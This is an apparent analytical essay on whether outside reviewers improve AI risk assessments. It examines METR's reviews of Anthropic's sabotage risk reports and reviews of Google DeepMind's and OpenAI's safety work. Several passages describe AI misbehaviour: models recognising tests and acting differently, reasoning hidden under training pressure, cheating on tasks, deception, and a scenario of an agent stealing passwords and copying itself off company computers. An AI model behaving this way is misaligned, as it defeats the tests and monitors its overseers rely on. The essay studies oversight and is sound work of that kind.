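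Potts and colleagues blame much of this on the diagram, which showed only the parts of the service that the clinic controlled directly. The earlier investigations and interviews strongly suggested that the most serious risks arose when patients moved from one service to another. Both groups worked from the same diagram, and a third group using it would have had the same trouble. The estimate of 190 doesn't include failures in places where neither group looked, because capture–recapture can't count them.

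An outside reviewer who works from the developer's diagram of Tern has a similar problem, because the diagram might show Tern, its safeguards and the company's monitoring but leave out the customer's overworked administrator.

### How people judge an incomplete list

People are also bad at noticing that a list is incomplete. A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, and those into more specific ones. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a tree for a car that won't start. The full version had six main branches (the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures would fall under each branch.

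Some participants saw a tree from which the researchers had removed the starting system, ignition and mischief. If they had noticed the gaps, they would have moved those causes to "all other problems". The researchers also gave the task to professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience, and published the results for both groups in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

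| Share of failures put under "all other problems" | College students | Mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| Tree with three branches removed | 14.0% | 21.5% |
| What the second figure should have been | 46.8% | 44.1% |

The mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students moved only about a sixth. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people, which seems a little harsh. Fewer than 30 mechanics took part, so the difference could be luck, but a later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, though they still didn't adjust fully. Expertise seems to help, but mechanics can still overlook that the starting system is missing from a diagram.

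In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail overall. If risk reports work the same way, one that leaves out a pathway will make the whole system look safer, and an outside expert who reads it first will be only partly protected from this effect. Reviewers who list possible failures themselves before reading the report, as Barrett and colleagues recommend, would be better protected.

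Slovic and colleagues also list kinds of failure that experts have tended to overlook. One is several safety systems failing at once. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems, but their electrical cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five. Another is how people respond to a safety measure. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on the flood plain, so the average yearly damage went up.

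Tern's developer could make both mistakes by storing a customer's backups behind the same administrator password as the database and telling the customer that backups make it safe to let Tern work unsupervised. An outsider might notice these mistakes, but so might an engineer who had read about Browns Ferry.

### Who foresees harm from AI

For AI, researchers have compared large collections of the risks that different groups describe, not lists that those groups made for the same system.

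*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) took 37,401 mentions of risk from the documentation that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face. It compared these with 967 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which compiles risks from expert frameworks, and with 869 incidents from a public database of news reports.

| Type of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of researchers' risks | Share of reported incidents |
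|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the developers' other mentions concerned bias and toxic content (44%) or technical failures and limitations (37%). These two types made up 27% and 24% of the incidents, so developers were worrying about problems that do occur. But they said little about people using a model to cheat others, even though fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that such harms are hard to foresee because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. They consider malicious use a blind spot for researchers too, though the gap there is small (17% against 22%).

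These percentages don't measure coverage. If Tern's engineers list 24 bugs and the only way a criminal could misuse it, misuse makes up 4% of their list even though they have covered it completely. The documentation is also a poor guide to what developers could foresee if they tried. About 85% of the risk sections contained nothing substantive, mostly because the developer hadn't filled in that part of the template.

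News reports are also a distorted record of harm. Slovic and colleagues describe a comparison of two American newspapers, which carried about three times as many articles about homicide as about disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. A deepfake used to swindle immigrants is more newsworthy than a speech recogniser that does badly with one dialect, so fraud may make up a smaller share of the harm from AI than of the news about AI.

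Users notice harms that experts leave out. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI into 47 types, and compared these with the 24 types in the MIT repository. The users' list fully covered 13 of the 24, partly covered eight and missed three, including the centralisation of power. It also contained several types that the experts' list lacked, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion and the extra work that falls on staff whose employer adopts AI too early.

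Some of the posts would interest the makers of Tern. One user came back to find that an AI agent had deleted their home directory. Another described a coding agent that hit an installation error, followed a malicious command hidden in the error message and let a hacker in.

But these users were mostly describing harm they had already experienced or worries about products they already used, rather than foreseeing failures before a release. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and better educated than most people, and 45% of the posts expressed general frustration. Their reports are most useful for the next release. Expert lists are similarly limited, according to *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), because they mostly organise known risks and give little help in anticipating new ones in a particular application.

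### Language models as extra reviewers

A developer could also ask several language models to list possible failures and treat each model as another outside reviewer. This would be cheap, but the models may all make the same mistakes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 models on the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The average answer was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts disagree far more. The models named people losing control of AI as the main cause in 88% of their answers, and hardly ever named malicious use. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones.

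Language models learn from much of the same text, so 241 matching answers from them may be closer to one opinion repeated 241 times than to the independent agreement of 241 people. If two such models listed many of the same failures, a developer who applied capture–recapture to their lists could wrongly conclude that few failures were missing.

The amount models write varies more when they analyse a specific machine. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) had models from five companies carry out STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, on three hardware systems, and found that some were more than three times as thorough as others. This result doesn't show whether the shorter analyses contained anything the longer ones lacked, which a developer choosing a second model would need to know.

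*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can complete parts of such an analysis very accurately when tested on analyses that engineers and researchers had already built. This could save the project team much work. But a model that reproduces what the engineers would have written doesn't improve coverage, and this kind of test might penalize a model for finding a real hazard they missed.

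Models may be more useful for bringing other people's experience to the project team. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several such tools, including Farsight, which finds reports of past incidents that resemble what a developer is building.

### Outside the team, or only a second group?

Security researchers have looked more directly at insiders and outsiders. In *Hackers vs. Testers*, Votipka, Stevens and colleagues (2018) interviewed 25 people who look for software vulnerabilities. Some were testers, who usually check a company's software before release, and the others were "white-hat" hackers, who often look for flaws after release in return for a reward. The two groups described similar ways of working but got different results, which the researchers attributed largely to differences in experience and therefore in knowledge.

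Interviews can't show how many flaws each group would find in the same program. Still, if experience makes the difference, a colleague from another department who used to break into computers for a living may add much more to the list made by Tern's engineers than an outsider who trained alongside them.

The outsiders in the capture–recapture example added nine failures to the team's 20. Their independence from the company may not explain all nine, because a second group of the developer's own employees might also have added some if they had made a list without seeing the first one. If the employees had also added nine, being outside would have contributed nothing, and the developer would have needed only a second group. If they had added three, the outsiders' different position or experience would account for the other six.

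None of the hospital studies included an outside group, so we can't tell from them which of these is more realistic. They show that a second inside group, matched by profession with the first, can add dozens of risks. Any study that compares one project team with one group of outsiders will therefore exaggerate the benefit of being outside unless it also includes a second group of insiders.

A developer could do this for its own releases. It could divide the people who know Tern into two groups, have each write a list alone, and give outsiders the same amount of time. Afterwards it could count how many failures each later group added and how many of those occurred.

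The hospital studies also suggest that outsiders would be most likely to beat a second inside group at finding failures in a service's dealings with people outside it. Everyone in the clinic's two groups worked for the service, and most of what they left out was of this kind. A family doctor waiting for a letter from the clinic would probably have mentioned it straight away. For Tern, the equivalent might be the customer's administrator, who knows which passwords people share despite knowing nothing about AI safety.

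## Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, reviewed from inside and outside

In 2025 Anthropic came close to running the comparison that the hospital studies lacked. A team of employees analysed whether Claude Opus 4 might cause a catastrophe through sabotage. The company's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, an outside organisation, then each criticised the analysis. All three groups concluded that the risk was very low, but METR's questions exposed a misunderstanding inside the company that affected a central part of the argument. This is probably the best public example of an outsider improving a developer's risk analysis.

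### One report, two reviews

Samuel Bowman, Misha Wagner, Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which runs to about 60 pages. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review. The report explains that the exercise was practice for a document that the company's policy would require once it had a more capable model. Anthropic published the report and both reviews on 28 October, but customers had been using Opus 4 since May, so no launch depended on the result. Everyone involved was therefore under less pressure than people judging an imminent release.

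The report covers nine risk pathways. In four, the model undermines Anthropic's safety research, code or training of later models. In another, it leaks the company's secrets. Two involve copies of the model running without the company's control or knowledge, and the last two involve sabotage at other AI developers and in major governments.

Anthropic (2025) supports its argument that each pathway carries little risk with three general claims: Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. The report gives no figure for the overall risk because Anthropic's staff did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on one. Without a figure, nobody can check the report's calibration. Two reviewers could agree that the risk is "very low" when one means one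 in a thousand and the other means one in a million.

| | Stress-Testing team | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship to Anthropic | Employees who did not write the report | Non-profit with no financial ties to the company |
| What it could see | The full report and the same information as the authors | The full report, selected internal documents, written answers and conversations with staff |
| What it did | Checked the facts and reanalysed many of the results | Criticised the argument, asked for more evidence and tried to verify some answers |
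| Where it disagreed | Some of the report's framings, in Bowman's words | Mainly how much the tests could reveal about hidden goals |
| Conclusion | Risk is very low | Risk is very low |

Anthropic asked both groups whether its planned redactions were appropriate. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research, another outside organisation, which had tested an early version of the model.

METR criticised someone else's argument rather than working out independently how Opus 4 might cause a disaster. It accepted that ruling out the nine pathways would be enough to show that overall sabotage risk was low. The exercise is therefore better evidence of whether outsiders can find flaws in an argument than of whether they can imagine failures that the project team missed.

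### METR's objections

The main disagreement was over what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would have to write out its reasoning to do anything complicated, and that somebody would notice. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mostly accepts this for complex tasks but not for simple ones, and recognising a test may be simple. Many drivers slow down without consciously deciding to when they see a police car. If Opus 4 had learned to behave well in tests just as automatically, its good behaviour there would be weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed.

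METR counted this as two of its three significant issues, one about hidden goals and one about the tests. These two issues slightly lowered METR's confidence, but it still agreed with the conclusion because Opus 4 had limited abilities and METR had experience with earlier models.

The other significant issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the complexity of the actions the model would need to take, mainly in two of the pathways. METR could not work this out because the answer depends on Anthropic's precautions. An outsider can notice that this kind of explanation is missing but usually needs an insider to supply it.

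METR needed no inside knowledge to spot some of the minor issues. Anthropic's report cited Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks as evidence that it was unreliable at complex tasks. METR replied that the two are barely related, much as a brilliant accountant can be easy to con. The report also cited trials in which auditors identified models that researchers had deliberately given bad behaviour. METR considered that behaviour so common and so surprising that finding it was little evidence of whether the auditors would catch something subtle.

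An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version lists 3 and 9. More than 11 of the original 23 issues were gone from the final version, because some of its 12 were new. If four were new, for example, then 15 of the original issues were gone. METR also raised some points in conversation or other correspondence, and Anthropic addressed them there.

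Reviewers may also drop an issue because the company explains itself better. Anthropic says its edits after sending the report to the reviewers focused on clarifying the existing situation rather than adding safeguards. If Tern's developer adds a paragraph about who reads the agent's logs, a reviewer may drop an objection even though Tern is just as dangerous as before.

### The question about training

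Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it acts, and Anthropic's argument relies partly on people and programs reading that text. This only works if the text reflects what the model is doing. If a developer penalises a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions something harmful, the model may stop considering harmful actions, or it may only stop writing about them. The text would look equally reassuring either way, so the developer would have damaged one of its main tools for telling which had happened.

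METR asked about this in its *assurance checklist*, a list of assumptions its assessment would depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. Other items covered, for example, whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability, and whether METR knew about every tool or setting that might make the model more capable. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, presumably so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

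Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In the final version, Anthropic acknowledges that training "likely disincentivized these models from revealing harmful information" in their written reasoning. It also mentions internal miscommunications that "became clear only in response to questions from METR". *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* singles out that passage as a success for outside review. Anthropic also says that working with METR helped speed up some changes in its practices.

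Many people at Anthropic had a chance to catch the mistake first. Technical employees could read the redacted passages, and the Stress-Testing team had the same information as the authors. Somebody who worked on the training presumably knew what had happened, so this was a failure of communication more than of imagination, as in many of the oil and gas accidents.

METR's independence may have mattered less than its checklist. If one of Tern's engineers asks a colleague whether the logs are complete, the colleague will probably say "yes, basically". It is harder to answer casually when the colleague has to confirm on a form that nobody has ever switched the logs off, and explain how they know. The Stress-Testing team could have sent the authors a similar form, but an outsider has more reason to write one because it can't assume it already knows how things work.

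The timing also makes it hard to tell what the internal team would have found alone, because METR received the draft internal review shortly after 20 August and was asking its own questions in the same period. Without METR, the Stress-Testing team might have caught the mistake in September, or it might have gone unnoticed.

After reading the checklist answers, METR requested more detail on five subjects.

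| What METR asked about | What followed |
|---|---|
| Training pressure on the model's written reasoning | Anthropic corrected its answer and revised the report |
| Accuracy of the company's monitoring | Anthropic shared evidence. METR considered running its own test but decided that it would add little |
| Signs of a deceptive personality in early versions of Opus 4 | Anthropic shared evidence about the behaviour and its attempts to remove it |
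| Growth in the computing used for training, adjusted for better methods | Anthropic explained its estimates privately, but METR could not verify them. The public report now mentions that METR received one |
| Whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report | Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of breaches of its policy related to sabotage |

The growth in computing matters because part of Anthropic's case is that Opus 4 isn't very different from earlier models that have caused no disaster. METR agreed that the company should keep the estimate private, since competitors could use it. The public therefore knows that an outsider saw the estimate and found the argument reasonable, but can't check the estimate or METR's judgement.

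### How independent the reviews were

Because METR could read a draft of the internal review, it is hard to tell which objections METR thought of independently. If the Stress-Testing team raised the same objection, METR may have thought of it separately or read it in the draft. An objection that only METR raised is easier to credit to METR, although the draft might have helped METR find it.

The report they reviewed also had some outside input. A few METR staff had given informal feedback on earlier drafts before the official review began, and both review teams then took part in several rounds of revision. This probably improved the final report, but it makes the report a poor record of what Anthropic's team would have written alone. A fair comparison would need a draft from before any outsider had commented.

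METR tried to check whether Anthropic's checklist answers were true by asking to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact the volunteers and other staff privately. But METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and that employee's account did not substantially contradict the company's.

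One interview is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose an answer is false and one in five of the relevant employees knows it. An interview with one of them, chosen at random, would fail to reveal the problem at least 80% of the time. If METR interviewed ten chosen at random, the chance that none of them knew would fall to about 11%. The real chance of missing the problem could be higher, because employees who volunteer are not a random sample and some may be reluctant to contradict their employer.

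For many other answers, METR had to assume that Anthropic was acting in good faith. Anthropic revealed the misunderstanding about training by investigating its own first answer and admitting that it was probably wrong. A company that wanted to mislead METR could have repeated the first answer, and METR's procedure would not have withstood a determined effort to game it.

The agreement about the level of risk also tells us little about which reviewers would best judge a more capable model. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* calls the conclusion unsurprising, since Opus 4 was a relatively limited model, and describes making safety cases for such models as "playing on easy mode".

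### Opus 4.6

The next review was much faster than the pilot, which had taken almost ten weeks from the main draft to the final version. Anthropic sent METR a draft report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points and returned a review two weeks later. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR had updated its review by the next day.

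METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again concludes that the risk is very low but not negligible. METR was less satisfied with the argument than in 2025, when it had agreed or mostly agreed with every major claim. It was now uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, because the model could probably recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial.

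METR also used evidence from outside Anthropic. On one set of long software tasks, it had found Opus 4.6 cheating in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice the rate of its predecessor, although METR warns that the comparison isn't rigorous. It also cited deceptive behaviour that another organisation had reported in a simulated business test. None of this is close to a catastrophe, but METR reasoned that if the company's assessment had missed some mild misbehaviour, it might have missed something worse.

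This contribution differs from finding a gap in a document. The Stress-Testing team could also have searched for outside tests, but METR runs its own tests on models from several developers, so it may have evidence that a company's employees don't.

METR raised another objection that required only careful reading. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 could not do the work of a junior researcher. None believed that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR compared this result with the system card, Anthropic's published account of the model's tests and behaviour. Three of the 16 had originally thought such a replacement likely, and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

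The five may have misunderstood the question, in which case asking them again was sensible. But METR is concerned that the follow-up may have pressured them. It would have been fairer to also follow up with some of the people who said no.

Even an uncontested result of 0 out of 16 would have been weak evidence. If one in six of Anthropic's researchers believed that the model could soon replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 16 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time:

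(5/6)^16 ≈ 0.05

METR also benefited from having reviewed the previous report. The 2025 version stated that its conclusions depended partly on the condition that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. The new report left out this condition, which a first-time reviewer might not have noticed, and METR asked Anthropic to restore it.

It raised no objection to another omission. The new report has eight pathways because Anthropic dropped leaks of its own secrets. In 2025 the company had called this the pathway it was least able to rule out, but also the one furthest removed from direct catastrophe. Dropping it may have been reasonable, but a reviewer who starts from the developer's list is more likely to question the pathways on it than those removed from it.

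After the revision, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones, leaving six significant and nine minor. Unlike in 2025, it published both versions of the review and listed every issue it had removed, so readers can see that it dropped one significant objection because it no longer needed to ask Anthropic to specify which abilities a model would need for sabotage. METR (2026) recommends reading the first version because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

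Anthropic resolved some other objections by answering them privately. METR worried that some training tasks might reward a model for seeking power. It downgraded the issue from significant to minor after Anthropic told it about a scan of the tasks and a human review of the results. The scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, though a basic human check suggested these were no worse than the rest. In such cases the public has to trust METR's judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

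In a private answer, Anthropic told METR that there were methodological problems with an experiment on the model's ability to do something suspicious without attracting attention, and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the company's other experiments.

METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if customers had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Nobody has such evidence before a launch, so the review is less useful as an example for pre-release analysis. A few weeks without a major incident also provide little evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

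### A conclusion that the evidence did not support

METR's most critical review covered the part of the *Risk Report* (February 2026) in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research and development.

METR (2026) found the evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had again relied on a survey of its staff, and had counted one missing response as a "no". METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because METR's earlier research had found that people answer similar questions inaccurately. Anthropic revised the report, but METR still did not think it adequately supported its conclusion.

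METR also identified a risk that the argument had missed. Anthropic had focused on AI taking over research completely, but AI might greatly speed up AI research while people still did part of the work, which could also be dangerous. In Tern's case, a developer might prove that the agent can't run a server by itself but overlook the administrator who now approves its commands without reading them.

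This objection comes closest of all METR's objections to what outsiders are supposed to contribute to a pre-mortem. It did not require access to secret documents. But it is only one example, and the public record does not show whether anyone at Anthropic had suggested the same thing and failed to persuade their colleagues.

METR agreed with the report's conclusion based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. Because METR had tested the model itself, it could find the report's argument bad without treating that as proof that the model was dangerous.

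A developer could easily misuse this kind of verdict by publicizing only the favorable finding. "METR agrees that the risk is very low" and "METR finds the evidence inadequate" are both accurate, but a board deciding whether to release the next model should pay more attention to the second, because the company may use the same weak method on a model whose risk is not very low.

### The August 2026 report

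In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The new report covers more capable models, including one that Anthropic does not intend to release, so the change does not prove that the earlier estimates were wrong.

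By then, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had held the power to request an outside review for more than three months. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not request one for this report, and he urges it to do so next time. So the first of these reports to raise the company's risk rating appeared without the kind of review the more reassuring ones had received.

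The insiders were nevertheless willing to report bad news. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) takes its headline from the report, in which Anthropic disclosed that the filters were off for eleven months. Mowshowitz had expected the company to have made mistakes at least this bad, but was surprised that it revealed them. A sceptic could answer that outsiders don't know what else Anthropic might have left out, and that an outside review with access to internal records would have been one way to find out.

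Mowshowitz's own commentary is a kind of outside review, though an uninvited one based only on the published document. He accepts many of the report's conclusions about current models but rejects the claim that ruling out eight pathways rules out serious harm in general. METR had accepted much the same inference in both of its sabotage reviews. Mowshowitz argues that if a company chooses eight dangers and prepares for them, its success is weak evidence about a ninth it never considered. The list would be better evidence if the company had prepared without knowing what was on it, much as a teacher learns more from exam questions that the class hasn't practised.

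On this point, Mowshowitz made a broader criticism than METR, although he had no private evidence to examine. METR had spent its time on Anthropic's evidence, pathway by pathway. But Mowshowitz was also writing after a serious incident at OpenAI, which made it much easier to see that a list of deliberate sabotage pathways might leave out something important. METR wrote its reviews in 2025 and early 2026, before that incident.

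The August report did include one new reviewer, Anthropic's own model, Claude. Asking Claude to review the report is circular, because the report assesses whether models like it have hidden goals. If Claude does have such goals and the report missed them, Anthropic would especially need a reviewer to catch the error, but Claude's review would be at its least reliable.

Claude did criticise the report, though. Like Mowshowitz, it warned that a company that knows in advance what its safety tests measure may end up improving the scores more than the model's behaviour. In March, METR had advised Anthropic to set aside some tests and never use them to guide development. A misaligned model could also make a sound criticism, but people can check this one without trusting Claude by asking which tests Anthropic has kept out of development.

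## Review designs, and the access and time they need

METR could question Anthropic's employees and read some of the company's private documents. Many outside reviewers see much less. For example, six people examined Google DeepMind's safety case using little more than what the company had published. METR and others advised OpenAI on its gpt-oss study before the company had finished it. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models.

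| | A published argument | An unfinished experiment | A competitor's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed what | Six outsiders, Google DeepMind's safety case | METR and others, OpenAI's gpt-oss study | Anthropic and OpenAI, each other's models |
| What they saw | Mostly public documents | A draft, details of the training data, transcripts and a one-hour meeting | Public models with some safeguards relaxed |
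| When they started | After publication | Before the final experiment | After release |
| Known cost | About four person-months | Several weeks, total hours unpublished | Tests in June and early July 2025, total hours unpublished |
| Best suited to finding | Gaps in the reasoning | Weak measurements | Bad behaviour that the developer's own tests miss |

### Reviewing a published argument

Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro would need two abilities to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. It would have to be as good as the most skilled humans at avoiding detection and have a basic awareness of its situation, such as how the company was monitoring it. Gemini did badly in tests of both, so the company concluded that it could not cause such harm.

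*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how the six reviewers, each working about one day a week for three months, tried to find flaws in this argument. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. In between, the reviewers worked from written material.

1. They studied safety cases and a framework for laying out claims, evidence and doubts.
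2. Each person read Google DeepMind's argument alone and wrote down any concerns.
3. They tried to establish what the argument covered. The company had not defined "severe harm" precisely, so they chose their own definition: a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or injures thousands.
4. They drew a model of the whole system, with eleven parts. These included the AI's memory and tools, the programs that monitor it, and the people who can stop it. Google DeepMind had mainly tested one of the eleven, the language model itself.
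5. They brainstormed risk pathways as a group and worked out four in detail.
6. They looked for counter-examples, read the research that the company cited and judged how much its tests proved.
7. They wrote three opposing arguments, which attacked the company's reliance on tests, on human oversight and on evidence about the product alone.

In two of the four pathways, today's model could weaken the company's defences and leave a later model free to do harm. A misaligned model might do this on purpose, or employees might hand over so much work to AI that they no longer understand their own safety systems. In the other two, a model does the harm itself, either to pursue its own goals or because an employee has given it too much access.

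The employee's mistake is the hardest pathway to reconcile with Google DeepMind's argument. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a safety researcher tests an AI agent in a supposedly isolated environment but gives it a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent collects passwords, sends them out and sets itself up on computers that the company doesn't control. Barrett and colleagues consider this moderately plausible without further precautions. Stealth and awareness would help the agent but aren't necessary, so the disaster could happen even if Google DeepMind is right that Gemini is weak at both.

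Most of the text is only about covert scheming, but the headline claim is that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming. A manager who read only the headline would think the argument also covered the researcher's mistake.

The reviewers also challenged the assumption that employees under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm. Google DeepMind relies on this assumption to argue that a model under similar supervision would have to be exceptionally stealthy to do so. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, a bad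 change got past the normal checks without anyone having to hide it.

These are good counter-examples, though slightly weaker than they look. Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as the threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were also accidents, whereas a saboteur has to get a harmful change past colleagues who might ask what it is for. But passing off one bad change as an honest mistake probably takes much less skill than Google DeepMind's argument requires. The reviewers needed no inside information to think of either example, and anyone at Google could have thought of them too.

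### Real gaps and missing information

A review based on public documents will always produce some objections that the developer could quickly answer. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that Google DeepMind may have had safety documents they could not see. It helps to ask whether a private document could settle each objection.

| Objection | Could private information answer it? |
|---|---|
| "Internal deployment" might mean Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | Yes, the company knows who can use the model |
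| The safety case doesn't explain who checks the model's work or who can shut it off | Yes, if the company has made these arrangements |
| It includes no log of hazards and no target for acceptable risk | Yes, if the company keeps them |
| Nine of the eleven tests of awareness are variations on one task | Only if the company ran other tests |
| The headline claim is broader than the argument | No |
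| Ordinary supervision has failed to prevent very costly mistakes | No |

The top three objections are requests for information. They would be serious if Google DeepMind had no answer, but the reviewers could not find out whether it did. The problem with the awareness tests is more substantial. In nine of the eleven, the model has to notice that it can't finish a job without changing a configuration file, so Barrett and colleagues think the eleven amount to about three different tests. Anyone can check that by reading the test descriptions carefully.

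Another objection is sound but not very useful for deciding on a release. Barrett and colleagues argue that a developer can't establish safety by testing a model from the outside, because systems that could cause severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion. A common rule of thumb is that after *n* tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. The developer would therefore need about three billion clean tests:

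3 ÷ 0.000000001 = 3,000,000,000

No AI developer could meet this standard for any capable model, so the objection applies equally to a careful release and a reckless one. It is a reason to demand other kinds of evidence, but it can't help a manager decide whether Tern is riskier than the company's other products.

The project team had also found many of the flaws itself. Barrett and colleagues list 20 objections to particular steps in the argument, and mark 10 as already raised by Google DeepMind. For example, the company had acknowledged that an AI might act too fast for its overseers, and that its comparison with human test-takers relied on very few people. The reviewers wanted the company to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. On these points, they were asking it to deal with failures it had already listed rather than finding new ones.

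A developer may not need to buy four person-months of review. The reviewers' pooled notes from their first reading already contained many of the problems that they later worked out in detail. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety engineering had spotted more of them. The paper doesn't count the problems found at each stage, but it suggests that experienced people could produce a large share of the objections in a few days of reading. The reviewers spent part of the later weeks reconstructing things that the company could have supplied, such as the model of the system. They say that with closer contact, they might have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing documents before doing anything else.

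The review also came too late to affect the release. Google DeepMind published its argument in May 2025 and expected it to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months. The review appeared in April 2026. If the work could be divided easily, six people working full-time could have finished it in about three weeks. That is slow for a company in a hurry, but not unreasonable for a decision about severe harm.

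### Advising on an unfinished experiment

OpenAI brought in outside reviewers earlier for its study of how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed a draft based on a trial run with an older model, o4-mini. OpenAI then carried out the gpt-oss experiments in light of their comments.

OpenAI asked outsiders to review its worst-case experiments rather than repeat them. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the experiments needed infrastructure and technical expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. Outsiders without these would probably have produced a weaker attack and learned little about the worst case.

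That is a good reason not to ask a small non-profit to retrain the model, but it doesn't apply to testing the model afterwards. SecureBio tested the retrained version on four of its own biology evaluations. According to Wallace and colleagues, the retrained model performed about as well as OpenAI's o3 on average, and three to five points better than R1, an open model from DeepSeek. A developer can therefore do the expensive training itself and have an outside group test the result.

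METR focused on ProtocolQA, which measures how well a model can fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. It was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the experts' scores, so a retrained model's result on it could largely decide whether OpenAI treated that model as dangerous. METR asked OpenAI to check the test and to train gpt-oss on more material like it.

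OpenAI did both. An earlier version of the test had made models look better than they were, so the company fixed it and retested all the models. It also had o3 insert mistakes into laboratory procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. Then it added a test based on 52 procedures scientists had used in their own laboratories, with changes that made the answers impossible to look up. The retrained model still fell short of the experts on both tests.

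METR commented before the final experiment, so OpenAI could make its simulated attacker stronger. If METR had seen only the finished study, it could have objected that the attack was too weak, but nobody would have known whether a stronger one would have succeeded.

METR's 17 recommendations fell into four groups.

| What METR recommended | Recommendations | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
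| Better ways to bring out the model's dangerous abilities | 7 | 5 |
| More tests | 6 | 2 |
| More information | 3 | 1 |
| A safeguard | 1 | 0 |

These add up to eight, although OpenAI reported adopting nine. The difference may come from METR's request for clear criteria for OpenAI's "High" danger threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists this recommendation as implemented, but METR considers it only partly addressed. When METR raised it again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or the reasons for them.

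A total of eight or nine does not show what was at stake. METR had helped improve the measurement, but the public still could not tell what result would have stopped the release.

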